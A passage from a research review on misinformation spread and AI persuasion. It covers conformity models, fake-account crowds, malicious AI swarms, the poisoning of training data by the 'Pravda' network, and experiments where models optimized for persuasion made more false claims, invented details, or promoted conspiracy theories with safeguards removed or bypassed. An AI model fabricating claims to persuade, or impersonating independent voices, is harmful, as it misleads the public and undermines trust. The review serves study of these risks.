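Anxiety and anger survived much more often, in 96% and 94% of chains. But when Ghafouri and Ferrara asked the model to rewrite the final text for a human reader, those figures dropped to 27% and 59%, again mostly because the text became hopeful. The model's instructions, the texts and the measures differed from those in the 2023 study, so the contrast doesn't prove that newer models have lost the older biases. A summary can also keep a bad event while describing it calmly.

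If models calm messages down, they might remove some of the emotional advantage of lurid falsehoods. But they also remove information that helps readers judge accuracy. In another of Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiments, a news article about library renovations began with 26 marked details and ended with about nine. The name of the city always survived, but percentages, quotations and expressions of doubt usually disappeared within a few steps. In a separate set of texts, very tentative claims became firmer and very confident ones became milder, until all were stated with moderate confidence. Human readers found the relayed texts more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts from them.

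A calmer tone does not make a text more accurate. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) found that recirculating model-written text made complete false claims more common but explicit endorsement of them less common. All these experiments used plain requests to relay information. A model trained on audience approval might instead make messages more dramatic.

### From attractive to false

Attractive features favour falsehood only if false messages have more of them than true ones do. Suppose a feature multiplies the number of copies a message gets by *r*, and that a share *f* of false messages and a share *g* of true messages have it. If nothing else differs, the relative fitness of false messages is

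*a* = (1 + *f*(*r* − 1)) / (1 + *g*(*r* − 1))

For negativity, *f* is 0.49 on Acerbi's hoax sites, and *r* is set at 1.2 for illustration. If 49% of true news is also negative, *a* = 1 and falsehood gains nothing, however much people like bad news. If 30% of true news is negative, *a* is about 1.04, and if none is, *a* is still only 1.10. With *r* = 3, close to Bak and Weed's estimate for engagement, *a* is 1.24 when 30% of true news is negative. The result therefore depends heavily on *g*, the share of true news that is negative, which neither Acerbi nor Bak and Weed measured.

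Some attractive features are probably common in true stories, since real events supply plenty of death, scandal and conflict. Davis and McLeod (2003) found that accidental death and murder were among the most common subjects on newspaper front pages throughout the period from 1700 to 2001. A teaching exercise from the Cultural Evolution Society pairs hoaxes with genuine news on similar themes, such as a fake story about a morgue worker who gives birth and a real one about mortuary attendants who steal from the dead. Disgusting and sexual details may give hoaxers a better opportunity, since Acerbi suspects that mainstream reporting seldom includes them.

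Accurate writers can also choose more attractive wording, though it sometimes misleads readers. *BAIT* (2026), a test of whether language models can spot biased wording in news, includes two versions of a jobs report. Both report 200,000 jobs lost and 30,000 gained. One adds that experts called the loss a "catastrophic collapse" and describes the gain as only modest, while the other gives the net loss of 170,000. The dramatic version could leave readers with an exaggerated impression even if every figure in it is correct.

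Several other features that attract people favour truth. People are more likely to copy a practice that works, so useful advice has an advantage over useless advice wherever they can see the results. Counterintuitive details may help only when they fit into a coherent story. The need to be plausible also limits hoaxes. Acerbi found few supernatural stories on the hoax sites, and he notes that readers would quickly doubt or debunk many disgusting or threatening stories if they were about public figures. Bak and Weed suggest that pictures help false posts partly because they look like evidence, which would make little sense if people sharing posts didn't care whether the claims were true.

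The same feature may also increase the spread of true messages more than false ones, or the reverse. Bak and Weed cite two studies from 2023 in which positive wording increased the spread of verified accurate content but not of misinformation. In that case *r* differs between true and false messages, and positive wording could give accurate messages an advantage even if it were equally common in both.

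## Prestige and conformity: who says it and how many seem to agree

People also judge a message by who passes it on and by how many others seem to accept it. A dull claim can spread because an admired person repeated it, or because it already looks popular. Both habits usually help people learn, but they rely on signs of respect and agreement that someone may be able to fake.

### Copying respected people

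*The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) explains prestige as a result of how people learn from one another. A novice hunter would benefit from copying the best hunter in the camp, but luck affects each day's catch, so the best hunter is hard to identify. Skilled people attract pupils, who offer help and respect in return for the chance to watch them. A newcomer can then copy the person others defer to, without measuring anyone's skill. Nobody knows exactly which of an expert's habits bring success, so the newcomer may copy useless ones too. The same tendency may explain why people listen to actors and athletes on subjects outside their expertise.

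Trusting respected people is a useful shortcut only if respect goes to those who know more. Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige-biased social learning*, found mixed evidence that it does. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, men with a high reputation as hunters had better aim, drew stronger bows and knew more animal calls, but did not have sharper eyesight. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, men whom villagers named as important knew no more about medicinal plants than others, although many of the nominations reflected who held formal office.

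People can produce some signs of prestige themselves, such as a confident manner, a job title or a suit. Jiménez and Mesoudi consider these easier to fake than attention and deference from others, because faking those requires many people to cooperate. An observer in a village can see who is paying attention, but a follower count on a social network shows only a number, and a reader can't easily tell whether the followers exist.

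People sometimes copy what others pay attention to, even when that attention is uninformative. In an experiment by Atkisson and colleagues (2012), which Jiménez and Mesoudi review, participants designed virtual arrowheads and could copy one another's designs. They were more likely to copy designs that others had looked at for longer. When the experimenters also displayed each design's score, participants still used viewing time about as much as the scores, although viewing time was unrelated to success.

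### Copying the majority

Suppose a share *p* of a population has variant A and the rest have variant B. Each learner looks at three people chosen at random. If all three have the same variant, the learner adopts it. If two have A and one has B, an unbiased learner adopts A two thirds of the time, while a conformist does so with probability 2/3 + *D*/3, where *D* runs from 0 for no conformity to 1 for always following the majority. *Model 5*, from the same online tutorial as *Model 3*, weights each possible trio by how often it occurs and obtains the standard formula for the next round:

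*p*′ = *p* + *D* · *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

The last factor is positive when A has more than half the population and negative when it has less, so conformity helps whichever variant is already ahead, regardless of whether it is true. With *p* = 0.6 and *D* = 1, A's share rises to 64.8% after one round and about 97% after five. If A starts at 40% instead, its share falls to 35.2% in the first round and continues towards zero.

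Following a majority can be sensible when its members judge independently. If three people each have a 60% chance of being right, copying the majority gives the right answer 64.8% of the time, compared with 60% for copying any one of them. With 101 such people, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if the 101 people are really accounts run by one person, the majority is right only as often as that person is.

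Henrich and Boyd (1998), in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, used simulations to study when natural selection would favour conformity. The simulated people live in groups whose environment sometimes switches between two states, each suited to a different behaviour. They learn partly by copying others and partly from their own imperfect experience. Some move between groups, and those with the wrong behaviour survive less often. Across 152 simulations, strong conformity evolved under most conditions. It collapsed when the environment changed in more than about 40% of generations, and weakened when individual experience was little better than guessing.

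In these simulations, the majority is worth following because some of its members have learned directly from the world. Agreement among people who have only copied one another is much weaker evidence. Nöbel, Jacquet and colleagues (2022), in *Conformity in mate choice*, describe economists' example of two neighbouring restaurants. If the first few customers happen to choose the worse one, later customers see a crowd, infer that the food is good and join it. Such a cascade is fragile, because a reliable public rating can reverse it. People also follow majorities to avoid disapproval, so an apparent majority may silence someone without convincing them.

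### Voter-fraud claims on Twitter

In *Negativity bias in the spread of voter fraud conspiracy theory tweets*, Youngblood, Stubbersfield and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the effects of content, popularity and followers. They used 3,982,990 tweets posted from 23 October to 16 December 2020 by 341,676 users in a community that promoted false claims of large-scale fraud in the 2020 US presidential election.

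They built a simulation with one artificial user for each real one, and gave each the follower count, activity level and tendency to write original tweets of its real counterpart. Time advances in steps of six hours. When a simulated user retweets, the chance of choosing a particular tweet is proportional to

*F*ᵃ · *T*ᵈ · *M*ᶜ / ageᵍ

*F* is the number of retweets a tweet already has, *T* is its author's follower count, *M* is the attractiveness of its content, and age is the time since it appeared. The exponents, which are unrelated to the *a* and *d* of the selection model, set how much each factor matters. An exponent of zero removes a factor. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* describes conformity with the same kind of exponent, where 1 means unbiased copying and larger values mean conformist copying.

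Youngblood and colleagues ran the simulation 500,000 times with different exponents. They compared how unevenly retweets were distributed in each run with the distribution on Twitter, and used machine learning to infer which exponents had probably produced the real one:

| Factor | Exponent (median) | 95% interval | Effect of doubling the factor on the chance of a retweet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier retweets (*F*) | 0.295 | 0.004 to 0.916 | 1.2 times |
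| Followers (*T*) | 0.362 | 0.007 to 1.663 | 1.3 times |
| Attractiveness (*M*) | 4.612 | 3.479 to 5.679 | 24 times |
| Age | 2.043 | 0.019 to 7.824 | Too uncertain to interpret |

Attractiveness has a mean and standard deviation of 1, so a tweet one standard deviation above average is about 24 times as likely to be retweeted as an average one. Youngblood and colleagues conclude that content mattered greatly, followers had a weak influence and earlier retweets were largely irrelevant. The evidence for the conclusion about earlier retweets is thin. At the median exponent, a tweet with 100 retweets is about four times as likely to gain another as a tweet with one, and at the upper end of the interval it is nearly 70 times as likely.

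The figure of 24 also needs care because the simulation assigned attractiveness at random instead of measuring it from the text. The researchers' separate statistical analysis did measure emotional tone. Its reported effect was 5.7% more retweets for tweets one standard deviation more negative, but the coefficient in the results implies only about 4%. Pictures or videos were associated with 52% more retweets, and an extra standard deviation of followers with 50% more. Negative wording can therefore account for only a small part of whatever attractiveness represents in the simulation.

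The same analysis gives a reason to think that authors matter more than this. Tweet length, media, follower count and tone together explained about 10% of the variation in retweets. Adding the author's identity raised this to about 68%. Some authors may write better tweets or have a reputation within the community that their follower count doesn't capture.

Twitter's ranking algorithm used information about authors and engagement, so the study also can't separate users' preferences from the platform's choices about what to show them. All the tweets came from promoters of the fraud claims, so the results can't show whether true claims spread differently. *Modelling rapid online cultural transmission* (Carrignon, Bentley and Ruck, 2019) did compare confirmed and debunked information on Twitter. Retweets of both fitted a model of random copying better than one of conformity, but the simulation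 left out followers and differences in content.

Youngblood and colleagues got a similar result when they removed those factors from their own simulation. Different combinations of biases can produce nearly the same distribution of retweets. *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures* describes this problem.

### Experiments that changed displayed popularity

Randomized experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide who sees which popularity figures. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) offered 14,341 people 48 songs by little-known bands. Some participants saw no download counts, and the rest were divided into eight groups that each saw only their own group's counts. Showing the counts made success more unequal, and different songs became hits in different groups.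 Both effects grew when the site listed songs in order of downloads. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

Salganik and Watts later tested the effect of false popularity in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008) by reversing the displayed song ranking partway through the experiment. Many songs kept their false rank, but the most appealing ones recovered over time.

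In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly gave each of 101,281 new comments on a news discussion site one fake upvote, one fake downvote or no fake vote. The fake upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised its final score by 25% on average. Users largely corrected the fake downvotes. The upvote effect appeared in discussions of politics, so it was not limited to subjects on which people have no prior views.

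These experiments give stronger evidence that visible popularity influences choices than the Twitter simulation does. But downloading a song or upvoting a comment differs from believing a factual claim, and none of the three experiments compared true messages with false ones. Committed believers who search for a hashtag may also pay less attention to popularity than people browsing unfamiliar songs.

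### When platforms rank by popularity

*Learning from Viral Information* (Dasaratha and He, 2022) shows that popularity can mislead even rational people who want to endorse accurate stories. In its mathematical model, users see a sample of earlier stories and endorse the ones they think are true. The "virality weight" sets how strongly the platform favours widely endorsed stories. Raising it helps at first, because a story's popularity reflects the judgement of many earlier users. Above a threshold, though, the platform can become stuck in a state where most of the endorsed stories are wrong.

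A simplified version with less sophisticated users shows how this happens. In this version, 60% of new stories are accurate and every story starts with one point. For each new story, one user adds a point to a story from whichever side, accurate or false, fills most of a long feed. If false stories fill most of the feed, they gain an average of 0.4 points from new stories and 1 from endorsements each time, while accurate stories gain 0.6. Accurate stories end up with 30% of all points. If the platform fills half the feed by popularity and half at random, 45% of the feed is accurate, so false stories continue to fill most of it even though most stories are accurate.

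If popularity determines only a fifth of the feed, 54% of the feed is accurate and false stories lose their lead. But if someone adds about 90 false stories for every thousand that people would have posted anyway, the accurate share of new stories falls from 60% to 55%. The feed is then 49.5% accurate, and a false lead can last. A fairly small increase in false stories can therefore have a large effect when a platform is close to the threshold.

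Dasaratha and He suggest giving popularity little weight when a topic is new and more weight later, so that independent evidence can accumulate first. Fake accounts would undermine this remedy if they posted early and looked independent. In *Cultural Evolution, Disinformation, and Social Division*, Bentley, Horne and colleagues see the greatest risk when popularity is prominent and the underlying information is hard to inspect.

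### Counterfeit respect and agreement

The conformity formula can illustrate how fake accounts could spread a rumour. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people believe a false rumour, and each person adopts the majority view among three accounts seen at random. Without fake accounts, the number of believers would fall to 352 in the next round. If 300 fake accounts also repeat the rumour, it appears on 700 of 1,300 accounts, or 54%, and the number of real believers rises to about 558. The rumour then has a real majority, so conformity will keep spreading it even if the operator deletes every fake account. If people copied without conformity, the fake accounts would still raise belief to 54%, but belief would stop growing once the accounts were gone.

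In practice, people don't sample accounts at random, because they pay more attention to friends and accounts they know. Most may never see the fake ones. During the Russian Internet Research Agency's Twitter operation in 2016, 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposure to its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) cites this case as an example of the limits of human-run operations, but adds that the agency also aimed to spread distrust.

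Language models make it easier to give each fake account its own voice. Older networks of fake accounts were often easy to detect because they posted identical text on the same schedule. With a model, operators can vary the wording and timing, keep track of earlier conversations and maintain a consistent biography. They can also give a fake expert a title, a portrait and a confident manner, which were already the easiest signs of prestige to fake. It is harder to fake colleagues who have worked with the expert for years.

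A mark of quality is informative when low-quality senders find it harder to get. Twitter's blue check mark used to be informative about identity, because the company checked that prominent account holders were who they said they were. In autumn 2022 it began selling the mark by subscription, and European regulators later fined it for the change. An honest doctor and an impostor pay the same fee, so paying it is not evidence of expertise. But at the initial price of $8 a month, check marks for 10,000 fake accounts would cost $80,000 a month, probably far more than generating the text they post. Paid marks may therefore hinder fake crowds a little while making a single fake expert more convincing.

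### AI swarms: forecasts and observed cases

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities, pursue shared objectives and adapt to people's responses with little human oversight. The agents can also work across several platforms. In a policy article in *Science*, they predict that one operator could run thousands of such personas in different communities and make a view appear to have broad, independent support. They say the swarm might also run millions of small tests and copy the winning messages at machine speed. They say these harms depend on how platforms rank and moderate content.

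Nine months later, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They describe a ladder of four levels:

1. People use AI to write, translate or vary messages.
2. People direct a network of AI personas with distinct identities.
3. Agents adjust messages and targets in response to engagement, with less supervision.
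4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals and reassign tasks among themselves.

In one of the best-documented cases, Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a state-backed propaganda campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI. A survey experiment detected no loss of credibility, but the study doesn't show how many people the campaign persuaded. Experiments have shown that small models on ordinary computers can cheaply write short political messages in the voices of different personas, but no one has measured the cost of a whole campaign, including the accounts and an audience.

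Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect combinations of people and AI to be the more immediate danger. In these campaigns, influencers, activists or ordinary supporters choose AI-written messages and post them from their own accounts. Readers see real people with real followers, and are misled only about whether those people's opinions are independent. Ethiopia's government already organizes supporters in a similar way without autonomous agents, through a "media army", paid activists and coordinated messaging. Because the accounts are real, a platform could remove every fake account and still leave this apparent consensus in place.

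Some operators appear to be faking agreement for machines as well as people. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues infer that its main audience is the software that collects training text for language models. An experiment by Waight and colleagues (2026) suggests this could work, since additional training on Chinese state-coordinated media made the output of openly available models more favourable towards China's institutions and leaders.

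Simulations of large bot networks often have the effect they are supposed to measure built in. In *BotSim* (Ng and Carley, 2026), simulated people come to believe a conspiracy theory after 72 exposures, so unopposed malicious bots eventually convert everyone. Bots that post accurate messages in advance prevent this more efficiently than bots that correct false ones, and about 1.6 of the advance-posting bots per malicious bot are enough to keep believers from becoming a majority. These results help compare strategies within the model, but the 2016 Twitter operation shows that repeated exposure doesn't necessarily change real opinions.

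Swarms could also spread accurate messages, but honest organizations would have to label their accounts. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues note that ethical limits on impersonation and deception put such organizations at a disadvantage. If a hospital publishes a thousand accurate posts under its own name, readers will still count them as one source, while someone spreading a rumour about the hospital can make a thousand posts look as if they came from a thousand patients. The disadvantage comes from being honest about who is speaking, so a dishonest operator could use the same trick to promote a true claim. But invented witnesses help false claims more, because true claims are more likely to have real witnesses.

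## What happens to accuracy when messages are optimized for persuasion

Choosing the best of many drafts favours accuracy only if accurate drafts persuade better, and researchers have begun to test whether they do.

### Choosing the most persuasive reply

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 19 language models and 76,977 UK participants (42,357 different people, since some took part more than once). Participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed the issue by text with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the position again. The 707 positions covered subjects such as healthcare, housing and immigration. The persuasive effect is the difference, in points on the 100-point scale, between these participants' final ratings and those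 of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

The researchers tried several ways to make the models more persuasive, including varying their instructions. Some prompts instructed the model to tell stories or appeal to the participant's moral values, one instructed it to present plenty of facts and evidence, and one instructed it only to be as persuasive as possible.

Another method was to add a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies. The researchers trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change a participant's opinion. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies at every turn, or 20 in the third experiment, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. This applied the earlier model's best-of-many-drafts method to every turn.

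Selection raised the persuasive effect of Meta's openly available Llama models by 2.3 points, from a baseline of 7.3. With commercial models it added only 0.6 points to a baseline of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' candidate replies were more alike, so selecting among them with the reward model made less difference.

### More claims and more errors

The most persuasive conversations tended to contain the most fact-checkable claims, true or not, a measure Hackenburg and colleagues call information density. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. The facts-and-evidence prompt (their "information prompt") produced the highest density and an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction to be persuasive. Appeals to moral values were less persuasive than the plain instruction.

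GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims from the conversations, and a version with web search rated the accuracy of each from 0 to 100. Claims rated above 50 counted as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, the ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. By this measure, 81% of claims were accurate. Each claim was rated separately, so a conversation made up entirely of true facts that favour one side would count as fully accurate.

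The information prompt made the most persuasive models less accurate. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this prompt and 78% under the others. The model also made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts, so the number of inaccurate claims per conversation rose from about two to more than nine. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

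Other ways of changing the models had quite different effects on accuracy:

| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama models: choosing the best of 12 replies | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama models: training on about 9,000 successful conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o: March 2025 version instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
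| All models: most persuasive conversations instead of average ones | +6.5 | −14.0 |

Selecting replies for persuasiveness, the procedure closest to choosing the best of many drafts, reduced accuracy only slightly. Accuracy fell much more between the two versions of GPT-4o, but that drop came from changes OpenAI made for its own reasons and did not describe, so it is weak evidence about optimizing for persuasion.

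The last row shows what a persuader might achieve by combining every method. Hackenburg and colleagues used machine learning to pick the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive. These moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. They contained 22.5 claims each, 30.0% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0%. (The preprint gave 29.7% instead of 30.0%.) The number of accurate claims per conversation therefore rose from roughly 5 to 16, and the number of inaccurate ones from roughly 1 to 7.

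Among open models given the same conversational training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Switching to a larger model may therefore improve both persuasiveness and accuracy, while telling the same model to present more evidence may make it less accurate.

### Whether the errors do any persuading

Inaccurate claims might have made these conversations persuasive, or they might just come with a large number of claims. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information. Persuasion did not rise, and the estimate was 0.7 points lower than with the ordinary information prompt, a difference that could be due to chance.

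This test was fairly weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it doesn't show how persuasive a model that lied freely would be. But a comparison across all the experimental conditions supports the same conclusion. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. Inaccuracy therefore looks like a by-product of making many claims. A model that has to produce 25 relevant facts in a few minutes presumably runs out of facts it can state reliably and adds plausible claims instead.

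*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) found a similar pattern with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Using the information prompt, the models competed against laypeople, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI systems were more persuasive than every group and made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation. When the AI had to keep its messages about as short as the debaters' and reply about as slowly, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it.

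Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. If only accurate claims persuaded people, counting inaccurate ones too should have accounted for less of the variation. In individual conversations, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

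Participants also hardly noticed the errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up". This is evidence against the idea that wary listeners keep speakers honest. Few people know enough about, say, the cost of a housing policy to question a made-up statistic. They may be much better at spotting false claims about their own workplace or street.

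Some of the newer models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Replacing a human campaigner with one of the more accurate models could therefore make a campaign more accurate, even if instructions to persuade make that model less accurate.

### Information prompts in newer models

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested the same information prompt on seven newer models with 19,145 participants and found no overall advantage over a plain instruction to persuade. In their second experiment, GPT-5 raised the share of people taking its side by 20.4 percentage points with the plain prompt but only 11.0 with the information prompt. The information prompt seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose effect rose from 17.4 to 20.3 points, and Grok 4, whose effect rose from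 10.4 to 13.7.

Chen and colleagues also had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Urging the participant to act, for example by signing a petition, had the strongest association with opinion change, while explicit sources and numbers had no detectable association. These are correlations, and a model may urge action when a participant already seems to be changing their mind. Rating a conversation for sources and numbers is also different from counting its claims. The results cover only two policy issues, but they suggest that the most persuasive instructions depend on the model. Someone using GPT-5 would have no reason to choose the prompt that lowered accuracy in the earlier experiments.

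Training methods have given inconsistent results too. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) tested texts from a small Llama model at different stages of training on 835 Americans. Training the model on examples of persuasive arguments made it more persuasive, but further training on pairs of better and worse arguments did not increase persuasiveness further. Hackenburg and colleagues had found a clear benefit from selecting replies but none from copying successful conversations. The two studies used different training data, and one tested written texts while the other tested conversations.

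Lin and colleagues (2025), in a *Nature* paper, studied opinions of candidates in three elections. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe the American experiment, in which more than 2,000 people talked with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. Ground News' *Studies* (2025), a digest of press reports, puts the shifts in Canada and Poland at about 10 points. Chen and colleagues note that Lin and colleagues tested the role of evidence by forbidding some chatbots to use facts, which made them less persuasive, but caution that such a ban may also make a model worse in other ways.

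Chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning candidates in all three countries. Both groups had the same task, so the loss of accuracy depends partly on what a model is arguing for and on the material it learned from.

### Training models to win over simulated audiences

In these experiments the researchers mostly used prompts or chose among replies. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models on audience approval, so that the preference became part of the model. They used two small open models with 8 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, and proceeded as follows:

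1. The model read a real product description, candidate biography or news article and wrote two competing messages about it. The messages were sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts, and the instructions told the model to stay truthful.
2. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members with different biographies. Each one commented on both messages and chose a favourite.
3. El and Zou trained the model to produce messages like the majority's favourites. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.
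4. The trained model wrote about 1,024 items it had not seen before, and the simulated audience compared its messages with those of the original model.
5. GPT-4o looked for false or harmful content in each message.

The trained models usually won more often, though not by much. The largest gain with this audience was for Qwen's social media posts, which beat the original model's in 57.5% of comparisons after text-feedback training. That training changed the share of messages with false content as follows:

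| Type of false content | Model | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.27% | +40% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70% | 7.23% | +27% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 4.79% | +189% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 5.53% | −29% |

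The abstract reports that disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 188.6%, which means that about 17 of 1,024 posts contained it before training and about 49 afterwards. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in misrepresentation, but the two figures come from different training methods. In the run with the 6.3% gain, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41% of pitches.

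Llama's social media posts became more popular with training while containing less disinformation, so appealing to this audience did not require making things up. Llama's disinformation rate started much higher than Qwen's, and both were near 5% after training.

Some of the errors also look too minor to have won anyone over. An article on a bombing in Quetta reported at least 78 deaths, and a trained model's post gave the number as 80. Other inventions could plausibly help, such as a sales pitch that described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone when the product description did not mention the material. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they could not penalize the invented detail. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and may punish fabrication.

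The results also depended on how El and Zou described the audience. When they replaced the biographies with demographic profiles listing age, income and similar details, the models again became more popular. Misrepresentation in sales pitches still rose by an average of 18% in relative terms. But disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and in social media posts it rose in only one of four runs.

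In their one test with real people, El and Zou showed participants pairs of sales pitches, one from the original Llama model and one from the trained version, and asked which would make them more likely to buy the product. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), so the gain in appeal carried over from simulated customers to people. This is not evidence that false content caused the gain, since only about one pitch in forty contained any misrepresentation.

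### From paid conversations to ordinary exposure

Conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study lasted nine minutes on average, and few people outside experiments discuss politics with a stranger's chatbot for that long. Participants could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, and they stayed for seven on average, so many probably found the conversation interesting. But they had signed up for a paid study, and nobody was arguing the other side or competing for their attention.

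A single written message is closer than a conversation to what people see in a feed. In the same study, 200-word messages written by GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.1 and 6.9 points, and conversations with those models were 41% and 52% more persuasive. Written messages can considerably affect people who read them to the end. But a short post has room for only a few claims, so any loss of accuracy from piling up claims should be smaller.

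The effects also fade. About 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the AI systems' average effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable by then. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that real-world influence may depend on how often people talk with AI. They add that messages generally differ far more in how many people they reach than in how much they persuade each person.

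These policy experiments measured agreement with a position. A person could hear ten claims for a rent cap, three of them false, and come to support it without believing or remembering the false ones. The figures therefore don't show how many false beliefs the conversations created, which would matter more for judging whether truth lost out.

### How strong the pull is

The largest drop in accuracy from deliberate persuasion in these experiments was about 16 percentage points, for GPT-4o with the information prompt. Reward-model selection lowered accuracy by about 2 points. In El and Zou's simulations, training changed the share of messages with false content by between −2 and +3 percentage points. So optimizing for persuasion usually reduces accuracy, though it sometimes has the opposite effect, and the size of the change depends mainly on the method.

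This kind of optimization raises *q*, the false share of new messages in the supply equation. Suppose each claim counts as a message, a fifth of messages are new in each round, and copying favours truth as before (*a* = 0.8). Raising *q* from 16%, the figure for average conversations, to 30%, the figure for maximally persuasive ones, would then double the long-run false share from about 9% to 18%, though most messages would still be true.

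By a rough estimate from the same data, a persuader would lose little persuasive effect by being accurate. The most persuasive conversations had 22.5 claims, about 7 of them inaccurate. At 0.30 points per claim, deleting those 7 would reduce the effect by about 2 of the 15.9 points, and replacing them with accurate claims might not reduce it at all. This assumes that each claim adds the same amount. Later claims in a crowded conversation probably add less, so the loss would probably be smaller. An accurate campaign would also have to pay for checking, even if it reused the same checked facts in every conversation. A campaign that skips checking avoids that expense and is about as persuasive, and its listeners are unlikely to notice the difference in accuracy.

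## True and false arguments compared when AI makes both

The policy questions in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had true arguments on both sides. A rent cap, for example, has real benefits and real costs. But on a question about what happened, one side can be false. An AI arguing that NASA faked the moon landings has to make up evidence or make innocent facts look suspicious, while an AI arguing that the landings happened can use a great deal of genuine evidence. If people can tell strong evidence from weak, the AI defending the landings should persuade better, though the other AI's freedom to invent evidence might make up for its lack of real evidence.

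The best-known early trial tested only accurate arguments. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which presented evidence against it. Belief fell by about 20%, and the drop persisted two months later. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*, the effect was four to five times what the team had expected, and they rechecked all the data.

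Costello, Pennycook and Rand had expected a language model to do well because it can draw on a great deal of information and respond to the particular evidence each believer finds convincing, but those abilities could help a liar just as much.

### Arguing both sides of a conspiracy theory

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, compared AI arguments for and against conspiracy theories in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose first rating was between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned each to an AI that argued for or against the theory. Participants could send up to ten messages and then rated the theory again. In every experiment except the third, the instructions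 allowed the AI to lie in either role.

The side arguing against a theory was nearly always the accurate one. An automated check against web sources rated 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o from which the research organization FAR.AI had removed nearly all the safeguards. Among its 1,092 participants, promotion raised belief by 13.6 points and debunking lowered it by 12.1. The difference could easily be due to chance, with a margin of error from about 1 point in favour of debunking to 4 points in favour of promotion. The second experiment repeated the test on 814 people with the standard GPT-4o. Promotion raised belief by 11.9 points and debunking lowered it by 12.9. OpenAI's safeguards rarely stopped the standard model, which tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to.

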